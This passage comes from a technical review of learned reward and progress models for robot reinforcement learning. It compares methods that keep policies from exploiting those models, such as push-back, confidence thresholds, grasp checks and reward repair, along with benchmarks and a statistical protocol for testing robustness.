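If there are no ties, a rank agreement of 0.31 means the model orders 66 per cent of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82 per cent. The first column hardly changes, so a test on successful recordings alone would have shown almost none of the improvement. Comparisons without real failures account for most of the gain here. In a smaller experiment on the LIBERO benchmark, such comparisons raised rank agreement from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding 1,929 real failures raised it to 0.92.

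Recordings of failures from the robot's own setting seem especially useful. Further training on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections raised Robometer's rank agreement on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.80. The vision-language model that Robometer is built on reached only 0.10 with the same extra training, so failure data alone were not enough.

Policies also learned faster with the full model than with either reduced version on two simulated tasks. Liang and colleagues chose tasks that a plain success reward eventually solves, so this experiment measures speed more than resistance to exploitation. On a real arm that had to put a bowl on a table, training with Robometer raised success from 20 to 85 per cent over 20 trials, compared with 55 per cent for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early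 and reinforced the mistake.

Robometer only partly solves this problem. Luo and colleagues found that training on Robometer's success estimate made an arm more likely to open the wrong drawer. Its comparisons between tasks may be too easy to prevent this. If two recordings come from different kitchens, the model can match the instruction to the kitchen without detecting which object moved. A harder pair would show the same cabinet twice, with the arm opening a different drawer each time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that many failures are rare, subtle or specific to one task, and that their data may not cover them.

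### Push-back

Instead of collecting every possible failure, a team can make the model cautious about behaviour that differs from the demonstrations. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, do this with a model that compares the current image with images of the start and the goal. It outputs a mean progress estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses its uncertainty. The reward is

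r = μ − 0.4 × H

where H is the entropy of the estimate, a measure of uncertainty that grows with σ. Tripling σ lowers the reward by 0.4 × ln 3 = 0.44. An estimate of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3 therefore earns slightly less than an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. This helps only if the model is uncertain about the states it overrates.

Ayalew and colleagues therefore add a second safeguard, adversarial push-back. As the policy trains, they collect frames from its attempts and train the model to lower its own estimates for them by 10 per cent:

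L_push = KL( N(0.9μ₀, 1/(g − i)²) ‖ N(μ, σ²) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. N is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. μ₀ is the model's current estimate, held fixed during the update, and i and g are the positions of the start and goal frames. If the model scores an overrated pose at 0.80, the new target for that pose is 0.72. If the policy keeps returning to the pose and the model reaches its target each time, the score falls to 0.28 after ten updates. The model still trains on time-based labels from the demonstrations, which keeps the scores of demonstrated states high.

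For states that appear in both kinds of data, the two losses conflict. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose both losses are squared errors with equal weight, and a share w of the training examples of some state come from demonstrations that give it the label y. The score settles where w(μ − y) + (1 − w)(μ − 0.9μ) = 0, which gives

μ = wy / (w + 0.1(1 − w))

If the correct score is 1, the model gives the state a score of 0.91 when half of the examples come from demonstrations, 0.53 when a tenth do, and 0 when none do.

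Push-back helps against exploitation because the score of an overrated state falls further the more often the policy visits it. But push-back doesn't depend on whether an attempt succeeded, so it also lowers the score of a correct route that no demonstration contains. LfCD-GRIP was designed to avoid this problem by restoring the reward for shortcuts between familiar states. Push-back can even penalize success that resembles the demonstrations, because a policy that finishes early and stays at the goal fills the training data with its own images of the completed task, which lowers w.

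Ayalew and colleagues may have seen something like this in one of their experiments. They trained policies on six simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task and five training runs. Push-back clearly helped with opening a door and hammering a nail. But on a simple reaching task, the policy succeeded within the first 10 per cent of training and its return then declined, more with push-back than without it. The researchers suspect that push-back penalised behaviour that was already close to the expert's. Their tests on a real robot don't help settle this, because those tests used a frozen reward model to weight recorded actions and didn't include push-back.

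Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, use a stronger target. They pull the estimates for the policy's own frames towards zero instead of 10 per cent downwards:

L_push = KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, σ²_prior) )

Under the same simplification as before, a state that is equally common in both kinds of data would get half its correct score, compared with 0.91 in PROGRESSOR. The actual effect depends on the variance of the prior and the weight of this loss, so ProgAgent can lower the score by more or less than half. When the researchers removed push-back, success on a simulated window-closing task fell substantially.

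The evidence for ProgAgent is thin, though. This ablation covers one task, and the main experiments cover three, all simulated. The abstract refers to trials on a real robot, but the researchers later describe transfer to physical robots as an open challenge. They cite the policy-invariance theorem, but their reward consists only of the shaping term, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

### Rewarding only confident progress

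RARM, a method by Yang and colleagues, withholds reward when it cannot estimate the robot's progress. It needs one successful demonstration. A network compares the robot's last few frames with every short clip of the demonstration, and the position of the best match is the progress estimate. A match counts only if its similarity exceeds a threshold, which the researchers calibrate by comparing the demonstration with itself.

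The reward is 1 when a confident match sets a new record for the attempt and 0 otherwise. In this example, the robot drops the cup once:

| What the robot does | Matched progress | Highest so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the cup | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Grasps it | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Drops it | No confident match | 0.35 | 0 |
| Reaches for it again | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Grasps it again | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
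| Carries it towards the shelf | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

This rule counts only the first grasp, so a robot cannot earn more reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the cup.

The robot still receives no direct penalty for losing progress. It keeps the reward for the first grasp, and its only incentive to hold on is the reward it can earn later. After a drop, it must also repeat several steps without reward. The reward also depends on history, since the same grasp earns 1 the first time and 0 the second, even though the policy's observations may be identical.

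The rule also rewards the number of new records, not their size, so a shortcut may earn less than a faithful copy of the demonstration. A robot that jumps from 0.35 to 0.90 earns 1, while one that passes through ten intermediate clips can earn 10. If the model mistakenly matches an early pose to 0.95, the robot gains only one point, but it then gets no progress reward for real work up to that level. The confidence threshold is therefore as important for keeping the reward informative as for preventing exploitation.

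Yang and colleagues tested the threshold on the same two garment-folding attempts that they used to assess Robometer and Robo-Dopamine. Without the threshold, the failed attempt earned about 1.89 times as much reward as the successful one. With it, the failed attempt earned half as much. The difference is large but comes from a single pair of attempts. On two simulated tasks, policies did worse without the threshold and also with an overly strict one, which rejected useful matches.

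On a real robot, the policy trained with the complete RARM method succeeded in 25 of 30 trials after 90 practice attempts at folding clothes, compared with 9 for Robometer's reward and 7 for a plain success reward. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the threshold, since RARM and Robometer differ in almost every respect.

Yang and colleagues also pushed the simulated arm off course during attempts to test whether it could recover. With a 20-centimetre push, the success rate fell from 95.6 to 48.2 per cent for policies trained with RARM, and from 48.8 to 23.7 per cent for those trained with Robometer. RARM's policies still succeeded far more often, but both groups lost about half their successes. With a 10-centimetre push, RARM's policies kept 83 per cent of their original success rate and Robometer's kept 71 per cent, which is better evidence that they differ in their ability to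 recover.

A confident match can still be wrong because the network's only input is colour images, and Yang and colleagues note that contact and grasp stability are hard to judge from those. An arm that copies the carrying movement with a badly held cup, or perhaps with no cup, might match the reference well enough to earn reward.

### Checking the grasp before moving to the next stage

A separate team tackles that weakness with an explicit check. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, present STDR, which divides a task into stages. A vision-language model finds the stages in 30 demonstrations per task, and a smaller network learns to recognise them. Until the task succeeds, the reward at each step is

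r = (k + p)/K

where K is the number of stages, k is the number of the current stage counted from zero, and p is the progress within it. If the stages are reaching, grasping, carrying and placing, a robot halfway through carrying earns (2 + 0.5)/4 = 0.63 per step.

Three checks can lower this reward. The first uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and resets k to zero when the reconstruction error is too high. The second sets p to zero when the image features are far from those of the demonstrations. The third, used only for grasping tasks, is a small network that predicts from the image whether the gripper has a stable hold. The stage can't advance until the network detects one.

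When the researchers removed the grasp check on two simulated tasks, the reward advanced to the next stage too early, and policies often moved an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way. This is unusually direct evidence for a safeguard, because a specific exploit appeared when it was missing. But the check addresses only that exploit, and it may not catch every bad grasp. On simulated cube tasks, policies trained with STDR did as well as those trained with hand-written rewards at pushing and pulling. They picked up the cube 63 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for policies trained with hand-written rewards. The researchers do not report whether false grasps caused that gap.

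STDR also gives its reward at every step, so it can favour lingering near the end of the last stage over finishing. The real-robot tests don't show whether policies exploit this, because the researchers only scored recorded videos in those tests.

The cup example shows how differently these methods treat the same behaviour:

| Behaviour | PROGRESSOR | RARM | STDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a correct route that no demonstration contains | Score falls towards zero as the policy repeats it | No reward until the robot matches the reference again | Reward drops to the first stage's level, or to zero |
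| Dropping the cup after a grasp | Lower reward per step if the model recognises the drop | No loss, but no reward for the second grasp | Lower reward per step if the model recognises the drop |
| Staying in an overrated pose | Reward at every step until push-back lowers the score | At most one reward | Reward at every step |

RARM does the least harm to a robot that tries a new solution, because the robot keeps the reward it has already earned and a separate success signal can still reward the result. STDR can reduce the reward for a correct detour. If the robot leaves familiar states halfway through carrying, its reward per step falls from 0.63 to 0.25 or less. STDR's developers say that it suits tasks whose stages always come in the same order. RARM's developers also describe covering different solution strategies as an open problem.

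### Why feedback on the policy's own behaviour is different

More demonstrations would make these methods less likely to penalise new routes, but would rarely include the cases that the reward model gets wrong. An overrated pose might appear in only about one in 1,000 frames of ordinary recordings, but in most frames of attempts by a policy that exploits it. Labelling the policy's behaviour therefore provides many examples of the errors that the policy exploits, even if they were rare in the original data. Cabi and colleagues used such labels to correct the "delusions" of their early policies.

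This approach has a drawback, because somebody has to let the policy exploit the reward before correcting it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried to find the mistakes before deployment. Their method, ReQueST, starts with random movements, which train a model to predict how the environment responds to actions. An optimiser then searches for an imagined trajectory τ that maximises

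J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the predictive model, J(τ) measures how useful a label would be, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory must be. A person labels every step of the resulting trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward model then trains on the new labels, and the process repeats.

Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. One maximises the predicted reward to search deliberately for reward hacking. If the model overrates the hovering cup, this search should produce a clip of it, which a person can mark as unfinished. They used the other three to search for trajectories with low predicted reward, trajectories unlike those already labelled, and trajectories on which several reward models disagree.

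In a simple navigation task, the agent trained near the goal in one corner of a square and was tested from the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST learned the reward without visiting any unsafe states, yet it classified all of them correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The researchers compared this with a reward model trained on labels of real attempts by a policy that optimised the current reward. That policy seldom went near the trap during training, so the reward model never learned about it, and the final agent failed 75 per cent of the time. Feedback on a policy's own behaviour therefore covers only the states the policy can reach from its training positions.

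The researchers designed this task as a sanity check and ran each experiment only three times. The best value of λ also varied. In the navigation task, the search had to be able to produce impossible trajectories, while in a car-racing game it worked best when the trajectories were realistic. For a robot, the predictive model would have to generate convincing video of contact and grasping, and the search would never find an exploit that depends on physics the model gets wrong. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels, so the study did not test whether people can judge imagined behaviour reliably.

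### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn a correction for it:

r_new = r_old + g

They first train a policy on the current reward. A person then compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as a previously used policy or one based on simple rules. They use these comparisons to train a network that computes g, then repeat the cycle with the new reward. If the old reward is wrong in only a few places, g should be easier to learn than a complete reward function.

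Suppose that the old reward gives an attempt that hovers with the cup 0.9 and an attempt that places the cup clumsily 0.7. The person prefers the second. The correction could raise the 0.7 or lower the 0.9, and an ordinary preference loss does not favour either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × average of g(preferred attempt)²

The λ₁ term covers pairs of attempts that the old reward ranked correctly, and keeps the correction for both attempts close to zero. The λ₂ term covers pairs that the old reward ranked wrongly, and discourages changes to the preferred attempt's score. In the example, the easiest solution is therefore to lower the score for hovering. The researchers argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high, so lowering them is usually the right correction. Both terms shrink over time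 in case that assumption is wrong.

The choice of reference policy matters. If the reference policy drops the cup, a person will probably prefer hovering, and the old reward also scores hovering higher. The λ₁ term then preserves the inflated score as if it were correct, until a better comparison reveals the mistake.

On simulated tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed all the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. The original rewards were hand-written formulas, so the experiments do not show how well this kind of correction would work on a network that scores camera images.

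### Learning from the outcome of each attempt

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, drop progress labels altogether. Their model, eVTA₀, estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed, given the instruction and the robot's recent images. It learns only from policies' attempts, each with a single label z, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training target at step t is

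yₜ = z at the last step, and yₜ = p̂ₜ₊₁ at every earlier step

Here p̂ₜ₊₁ is the success probability that a slowly updated copy of the model predicts when also given the next image. Information about the outcome therefore spreads backwards through the attempt over many updates. Wu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and an ideal model, this procedure gives the true probability of success at every step.

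A reward based on the probability of success is harder to exploit than one based on resemblance to a demonstration, because its score depends on whether attempts go on to succeed. If 100 attempts pass through the overrated hovering pose and 10 succeed, the pose's score should settle near 0.10, even if the cup appears to be on the shelf. A correct route that no demonstration contains should score high if it usually leads to success, whereas push-back would lower its score.

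Loops are also less of a problem. An ideal model's score has an expected change of zero at every point under the policy that produced the data. A loop that raised the score on average would break this rule, so training on attempts that contain the loop should remove the gain.

The model still depends on what the camera shows. If it cannot distinguish a hovering cup from a placed one, it gives both the same score. As hovering becomes more common, that score falls, so the robot also gets less reward for actually placing the cup.

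Wu and colleagues use p̂ − 1 as the reward at each step, which is always zero or negative. Without discounting, a robot that hovers at a score of 0.9 for twenty steps loses 2 points, and it can stop the losses by finishing. It would gain 18 points if the reward were p̂ itself. However, if failure also ends an attempt, the formula can encourage the robot to fail early. A robot with a 10 per cent chance of success loses 0.9 per step, so it could lose less by knocking the cup off the table than by continuing to try.

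Success probability also depends on the policy. A good grasp gets a low score if the policy that produced the data usually drops the cup afterwards, and that score is out of date once the policy improves. Wu and colleagues therefore alternate between training the policy and updating the reward model with the policy's new attempts.

On real manipulation tasks, updating the reward led to success rates 8 to 12 per cent higher overall than keeping eVTA₀ frozen, and 15 to 20 per cent higher under conditions that differed from the training data. The amount of data and policy training was the same in both cases. This is good evidence for continued updating, but it doesn't show directly that the policies had been exploiting the frozen model, since an outdated reward can also slow learning by being uninformative.

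The simulated experiments compared eVTA₀ with other rewards over 6,400 attempts per task suite. On long LIBERO tasks, eVTA₀ raised success by 10.8 percentage points over the initial policy, while Robometer's reward lowered it by 13.8 points. A test on recorded demonstrations alone would have favored Robometer. After further training on LIBERO, its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with forward progress in demonstrations, compared with 0.84 for eVTA₀. But eVTA₀ was better at lowering its score as the robot moved away from completion (0.77 against 0.61) and at ranking successful attempts above failed ones.

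### The cost in human labels

These ways of correcting a reward ask for very different amounts of human work:

| Method | What a person labels | How precisely the label locates a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cabi and colleagues | A progress curve for selected attempts | To a moment in the attempt |
| Reddy and colleagues | Every step of an imagined attempt | To a single step |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Which of two attempts is better | To one of the two attempts |
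| Wu and colleagues | Whether an attempt succeeded | To the attempt as a whole |

A person can label an attempt as a success or failure in seconds, often while resetting the scene. But the label contains little information, so the model needs many attempts to learn where things went wrong. A progress curve takes longer to draw but identifies the mistake immediately. In Cabi and colleagues' USB experiment, about 65 new curves during training were enough.

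Outcome labels are least useful when the policy rarely succeeds. If every attempt fails, an estimate of zero everywhere fits the labels, and the reward is no more informative than a success signal. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving some failed attempts a final target above zero. Progress values assigned by a person could also help, because they distinguish a robot that dropped the cup at the edge of the shelf from one that never reached it.

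## What would count as evidence of robustness?

Most published tests of progress models fall into five kinds, and each leaves a different question open.

| Test | What researchers check | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error against human scores | How far the model's score is from a person's | Whether a policy can reach the states with large errors |
| Rank correlation with time | Whether later frames of a successful recording score higher | Whether the score falls when the robot loses progress |
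| Ordering of attempts | Whether successes score above partial successes and failures | Whether the rewards for single steps are right |
| Unanswerable cases | Whether the model declines to give a score when it lacks the necessary information | How accurate its other scores are |
| Success of a trained policy | How often the robot succeeds after training on the reward | Whether the policy also learned to exploit the reward |

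In their July 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues sort benchmarks into three groups. Fidelity benchmarks, which include the first four tests in the table, measure whether scores match the real state of the task. Robustness benchmarks measure whether scores keep their meaning with a new task, camera or robot, or when an attempt includes failures and retries. Usefulness benchmarks measure whether scores help with tasks such as training a policy or choosing between recordings. Doing well in one group doesn't guarantee doing well in another. A reward can improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully, and an accurate model can be too noisy or too slow for control.

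A benchmark has a fixed set of videos, so it does not test whether a reward function resists a policy trained to maximise its score. Policy-training tests do involve an optimiser, but they usually measure success rate, speed and stability of learning. Those measures would have missed the wrong-drawer failures in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

### Rank correlation and the clock

Suppose a model ignores the camera and outputs only elapsed time, t/T. The usual rank correlation for n frames without ties is

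ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's position in time and its position in the model's ordering. The clock puts every frame in the right place, so every d is zero and ρ is 1. Any other score that rises at every frame also gets 1.

An accurate model can have a lower rank correlation with time than a model whose predictions always rise. In the first example of a progress annotation, the robot dropped the cup, recovered it and finished the task, and the annotated values were 0, 35, 50, 10, 35, 70 and 100. A model that reproduced these values exactly would have a rank correlation with time of 0.77.

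Generative Value Learning (GVL), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes it harder for a model to rely on elapsed time. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how GVL shuffles the frames of a video and prompts a general vision-language model to estimate how complete the task is in each one. The model therefore can't just raise its estimate from one frame to the next. Researchers then measure the correlation between the estimates and the original order of the frames.

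Shuffling the frames changes the model's input, but the measure still compares its output with the frames' order in time. A model can therefore do perfectly by working out which frames came later, and it is penalised if it correctly lowers its score after a drop. OpenGVL, a public leaderboard that uses this measure, had only successful demonstrations when *RoboReward* reviewed it, so it tests whether a model can follow a normal execution but not whether it can recognise a failed one.

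### Single images and unanswerable cases

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Progress-Bench, a benchmark that removes elapsed time from the input. The model is given a single image and a demonstration of the whole task, either as pictures of the main steps or as written instructions. It must output the task's progress as a percentage, or "N/A" if the image and the demonstration don't match. The benchmark has 3,325 images from 240 recordings of people operating robots.

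The labels assign a progress value to each main step and interpolate linearly between these values, which is accurate only if progress within a step is steady. Zhang, Qian and colleagues inspected 100 recordings and found that 86 were fully smooth.

The table shows results for four of the models with picture demonstrations. A lower error is better.

| Model | Error | Rank correlation | Answerable images wrongly refused |
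|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM-3B, which the researchers trained for this task | 13.8 | 0.90 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.9 | 0.89 | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.0 | 0.60 | 5.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 35.2 | 0.57 | 37.1% |

Written demonstrations were harder, and GPT-5's rank correlation fell to 0.56 because the model had to work out the state of the scene from a list of actions. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the correlation was 0.84 when the image and the demonstration came from the same camera viewpoint and 0.51 when they came from different ones. Several models gave mostly the same few answers, such as 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

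Most models also gave a percentage when the right answer was "N/A". InternVL3.5-38B recognised many of these cases, but it also refused more than a third of the images it should have scored, so a test of unanswerable cases has to report both correct and incorrect refusals. The researchers created the unanswerable cases by changing the image or the demonstration so that the two no longer matched, which is different from a robot arm blocking the camera's view of the object. The tasks also advance mostly without setbacks, so the benchmark provides little evidence about drops and retries.

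A progress model's benchmark result may not hold on a robot that gives the model less information than the benchmark did. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested progress models on tasks where the image alone doesn't determine progress. Their error fell by 77 to 82 per cent when they received the right context, but receiving the whole history of the attempt was not enough.

### How the RoboReward benchmark works

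Tony Lee, Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues published *RoboReward* in January 2026. It includes a dataset, a benchmark called RoboRewardBench and two reward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models watch a whole attempt and give it a single score:

1. Nothing relevant to the task has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change.
3. There is good progress, but the result misses a major requirement or several smaller ones.
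4. The result misses one minor requirement.
5. The task is complete.

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Lee and colleagues took at most 1,200 videos from each of its component datasets and scored them all 5, since they show successful executions. They added policy rollouts from RoboArena, which include real failures, and converted the evaluators' 0–100 scores to a 1–5 scale.

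The researchers created more low-scoring examples by pairing some successful videos with new instructions. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions that the video would satisfy to different degrees, a smaller model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the result. This produces partial successes as well as complete failures. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial credit for the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot moved the pepper. They also cut successful videos short and used GPT-5 mini to check the scores.

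This produced 45,072 training examples, 6,232 validation examples and 2,831 test examples, with different task descriptions in each set. One person checked each test example and accepted or rejected its score. The screen showed GPT-5 mini's explanation of the score, which may have made people more likely to accept it. The researchers discarded rejected examples, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Because only one person checked each example, there is no estimate of how often two people would agree.

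### The ranking

The main measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the label. Giving 4 to an attempt labeled 5 is an error of 1. The table shows some of the 22 models, all from 2025 apart from the researchers' own. The last column covers only RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people.

| Rank | Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
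| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point for RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The overall figure gives equal weight to each of 23 groups of recordings, so RoboArena counts for only 4 per cent of it despite supplying 35 per cent of the test episodes (1,000 of 2,831). Training reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's error by 0.079 on RoboArena, compared with 0.227 overall. GPT-5 mini helped to create and check many of the labels outside RoboArena, which may have favoured it on the overall measure. On RoboArena, it does slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

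An ablation of the 4B model supports the same conclusion. When it was trained without the altered instructions and shortened videos, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena hardly changed (0.806 and 0.797). Lee and colleagues conclude that the artificial failures help the model generalise beyond RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot. But most of the test failures outside RoboArena came from the same procedure as the artificial training failures, so the ablation doesn't show how much the artificial failures help with real failures on other robots.

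The average error also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from harmful ones. Scoring four attempts one point too low adds as much error as giving a complete failure a 5, but only the second mistake rewards a policy for failing.

Lee and colleagues give several examples of large mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The model gave a score of 5 to the attempt that missed the drawer handle, and to one that ended with a toy monkey apparently still hanging above the towel where the robot should have put it. It gave a 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. Its description of the missed-handle video included fingers closing around the handle and an arm pulling the box along. The model had apparently filled in what normally happens after a gripper approaches a handle.

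### Did lower error lead to better policies?

In simulation, reward models that were more accurate on held-out recordings usually produced better policies. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three tasks, using versions of a reward model from different points in its training as well as the original model. The correlation between accuracy and the policies' eventual performance was 0.83. But many of these reward models were versions of the same network, some of them barely trained, so a much better version would be expected to help. The result doesn't show that a model with an error of 0.67 is reliably better than one with an error of 0.69 when the two have different weaknesses.

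They then trained policies on a real arm for 6,000 steps per task. Neither reward model had further training on these tasks, and 20 trials per task gave these success rates:

| Reward used in training | Put the monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement of success | 75% | 90% |

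RoboReward 8B clearly improved the policy on both tasks. In the final trials of the monkey task, its lead over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (10 successes against 2) is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Human rewards did better still, but the difference between 15 and 10 successes in 20 trials could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The person also gave only scores of 0 or 1, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5, so the experiment varied the type of reward as well as its source.

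The more accurate reward model again led to the better policies. But with only two models, a measure unrelated to policy performance would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

In the drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues, training on RoboReward 8B increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The reward model had given both kinds of attempt an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 over all attempts. Low error on recorded videos is therefore useful evidence that a policy can learn a task from a reward, but it does not show that the reward resists exploitation.

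### Benchmarks built around failures

The newest large benchmark, from November 2026, concentrates on cases where apparent progress differs from real progress. For RRM-Bench-1K, Liang, Lin and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. Annotators marked when the robot met a requirement and when it undid one. A program turned these marks into a progress curve that can fall. The researchers used the videos to test four things:

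- whether an action had its intended effect, such as removing a stain
- whether the robot used the right object and destination
- whether a completed step stayed complete
- whether the camera showed enough to judge the task

They tested 27 systems, including general models from late 2026. The table compares the clock with some of them. In the last column, 1 would mean that a model detected every fall in progress and never reported a false one.

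| Model | Correlation with time in successful videos | Rank agreement with final outcomes | Detection of falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |

The clock has the highest correlation with time, but it can't rank outcomes because it gives every finished video a score of 1, and it can't detect setbacks because its score never falls. The strongest general models rank finished attempts well but still miss most setbacks. In these tests, GPT-6.1 Sol saw the whole video at once and found only 24 per cent of the setbacks, though 74 per cent of those it reported were real. When it compared two images at a time, it found 36 per cent, but only a third of those it reported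 were real.

RoboReward 4B scored low partly because it can give only five different scores and was built to judge finished attempts. It did that job well. The 10% of attempts it scored highest contained about twice the usual share of complete successes. A model can therefore be good enough to choose recordings but too coarse to reward individual steps.

Placing an object in the wrong location was an especially difficult error to detect. General models detected dropped objects fairly well, but they reported a loss of progress after a wrong placement barely more often than they did overall. A drop looks like a setback, but a neat placement looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. When the camera showed none of the task, most systems that compared pairs of images still reported progress. None of the tested interfaces allowed a model to report that the evidence was insufficient.

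Better prompts may help. *D&A* (2026) notes that general models often report progress in failed attempts. Its method prompts the model to describe the scene and then score that description against explicit criteria. This helps only if the description is accurate, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 described a grasp that never happened.

RRM-Bench-1K is a much harder test of fidelity than correlation with time, and the failures it contains come from real policies. But those policies did not train against the models being tested, so the benchmark can reveal weaknesses that an optimiser might exploit, but not how easily a policy would find them.

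### A test for reward hacking

A direct test of robustness requires training policies against the reward model and measuring what they do, for example on the cup task.

Researchers must measure the true reward independently of the learned reward model. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, a simulator can check whether the cup rests on the shelf and the gripper has let go. On a real robot, a sensor or a person who cannot see the learned reward can check this instead. Researchers must not use this measurement to choose when to stop training or which policy to keep, because that would hide failures that appear late in training.

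The reward model must stay frozen, because new labels could correct an exploit before anyone measured it. Control policies should train on the true reward with the same starting policy, optimiser and number of attempts. If the control policies and the policies trained on the reward model both become more likely to knock over the cup, the training method is a more likely cause than the reward model.

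A test of robustness has to increase optimisation pressure, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in their experiments with language models, because a test that stops after 100 attempts gives little evidence about training for 5,000. Researchers can save the policy at regular intervals and plot the learned reward and the true reward against the policy's distance from its starting point.

Testing with more than one optimiser is necessary because algorithms explore differently. Luo and colleagues used two algorithms, two tasks and two reward models in a restricted version of their experiment. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 training runs, so a single run could easily have given the wrong impression.

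Finally, someone should inspect the states with the highest learned reward. If 1 frame in 1,000 is badly overrated, a random sample of 100 frames has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Sorting the frames by score brings such frames to the top. A person who doesn't know the scores can judge the top 100 from each run, mixed with 100 random frames for comparison.

Researchers must decide in advance what counts as an exploit. For example, they could count an exploit when the learned reward rises while true success stays flat or falls, or when some failure becomes at least five percentage points more common than in the control runs. The second condition is needed to catch the wrong-drawer result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language-model evaluation, recommends reporting the number of independent runs and whether the behaviour persists after researchers close the loophole.

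### Predicting and closing a loophole

Luo and colleagues closed the loophole in their drawer task. After each simulated attempt, they copied the scene, put every object not mentioned in the instruction back in its original place, and rendered new images for Robometer to score. In these images, an attempt that opened only the wrong drawer looked as if no drawer had moved.

Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true reward. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. On the real arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, less than half the rate for policies trained on the ordinary Robometer reward. This is strong evidence that the reward for moving the wrong object caused the wrong-drawer failures.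 The repair requires a simulator that can reset individual objects during training.

They also turned the reasoning behind their stacking predictions into a general check that needs no policy training. It flags a reward if a named failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures scored well above the overall average with the ordinary Robometer reward. After the repair, they scored below it (0.19 against 0.27). The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training.

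The check required between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, so it is a sensible first step. But it works only for failures that somebody has named and that the starting policy already produces. A policy may develop others later in training.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose 20 independent training runs produce no exploit. If the true probability of an exploit is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest p that is still compatible with it at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

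(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A reward model that a policy exploits in 14 per cent of training runs could therefore pass the test. The table gives the corresponding limit for other numbers of runs.

| Runs with no exploit | Highest exploit rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

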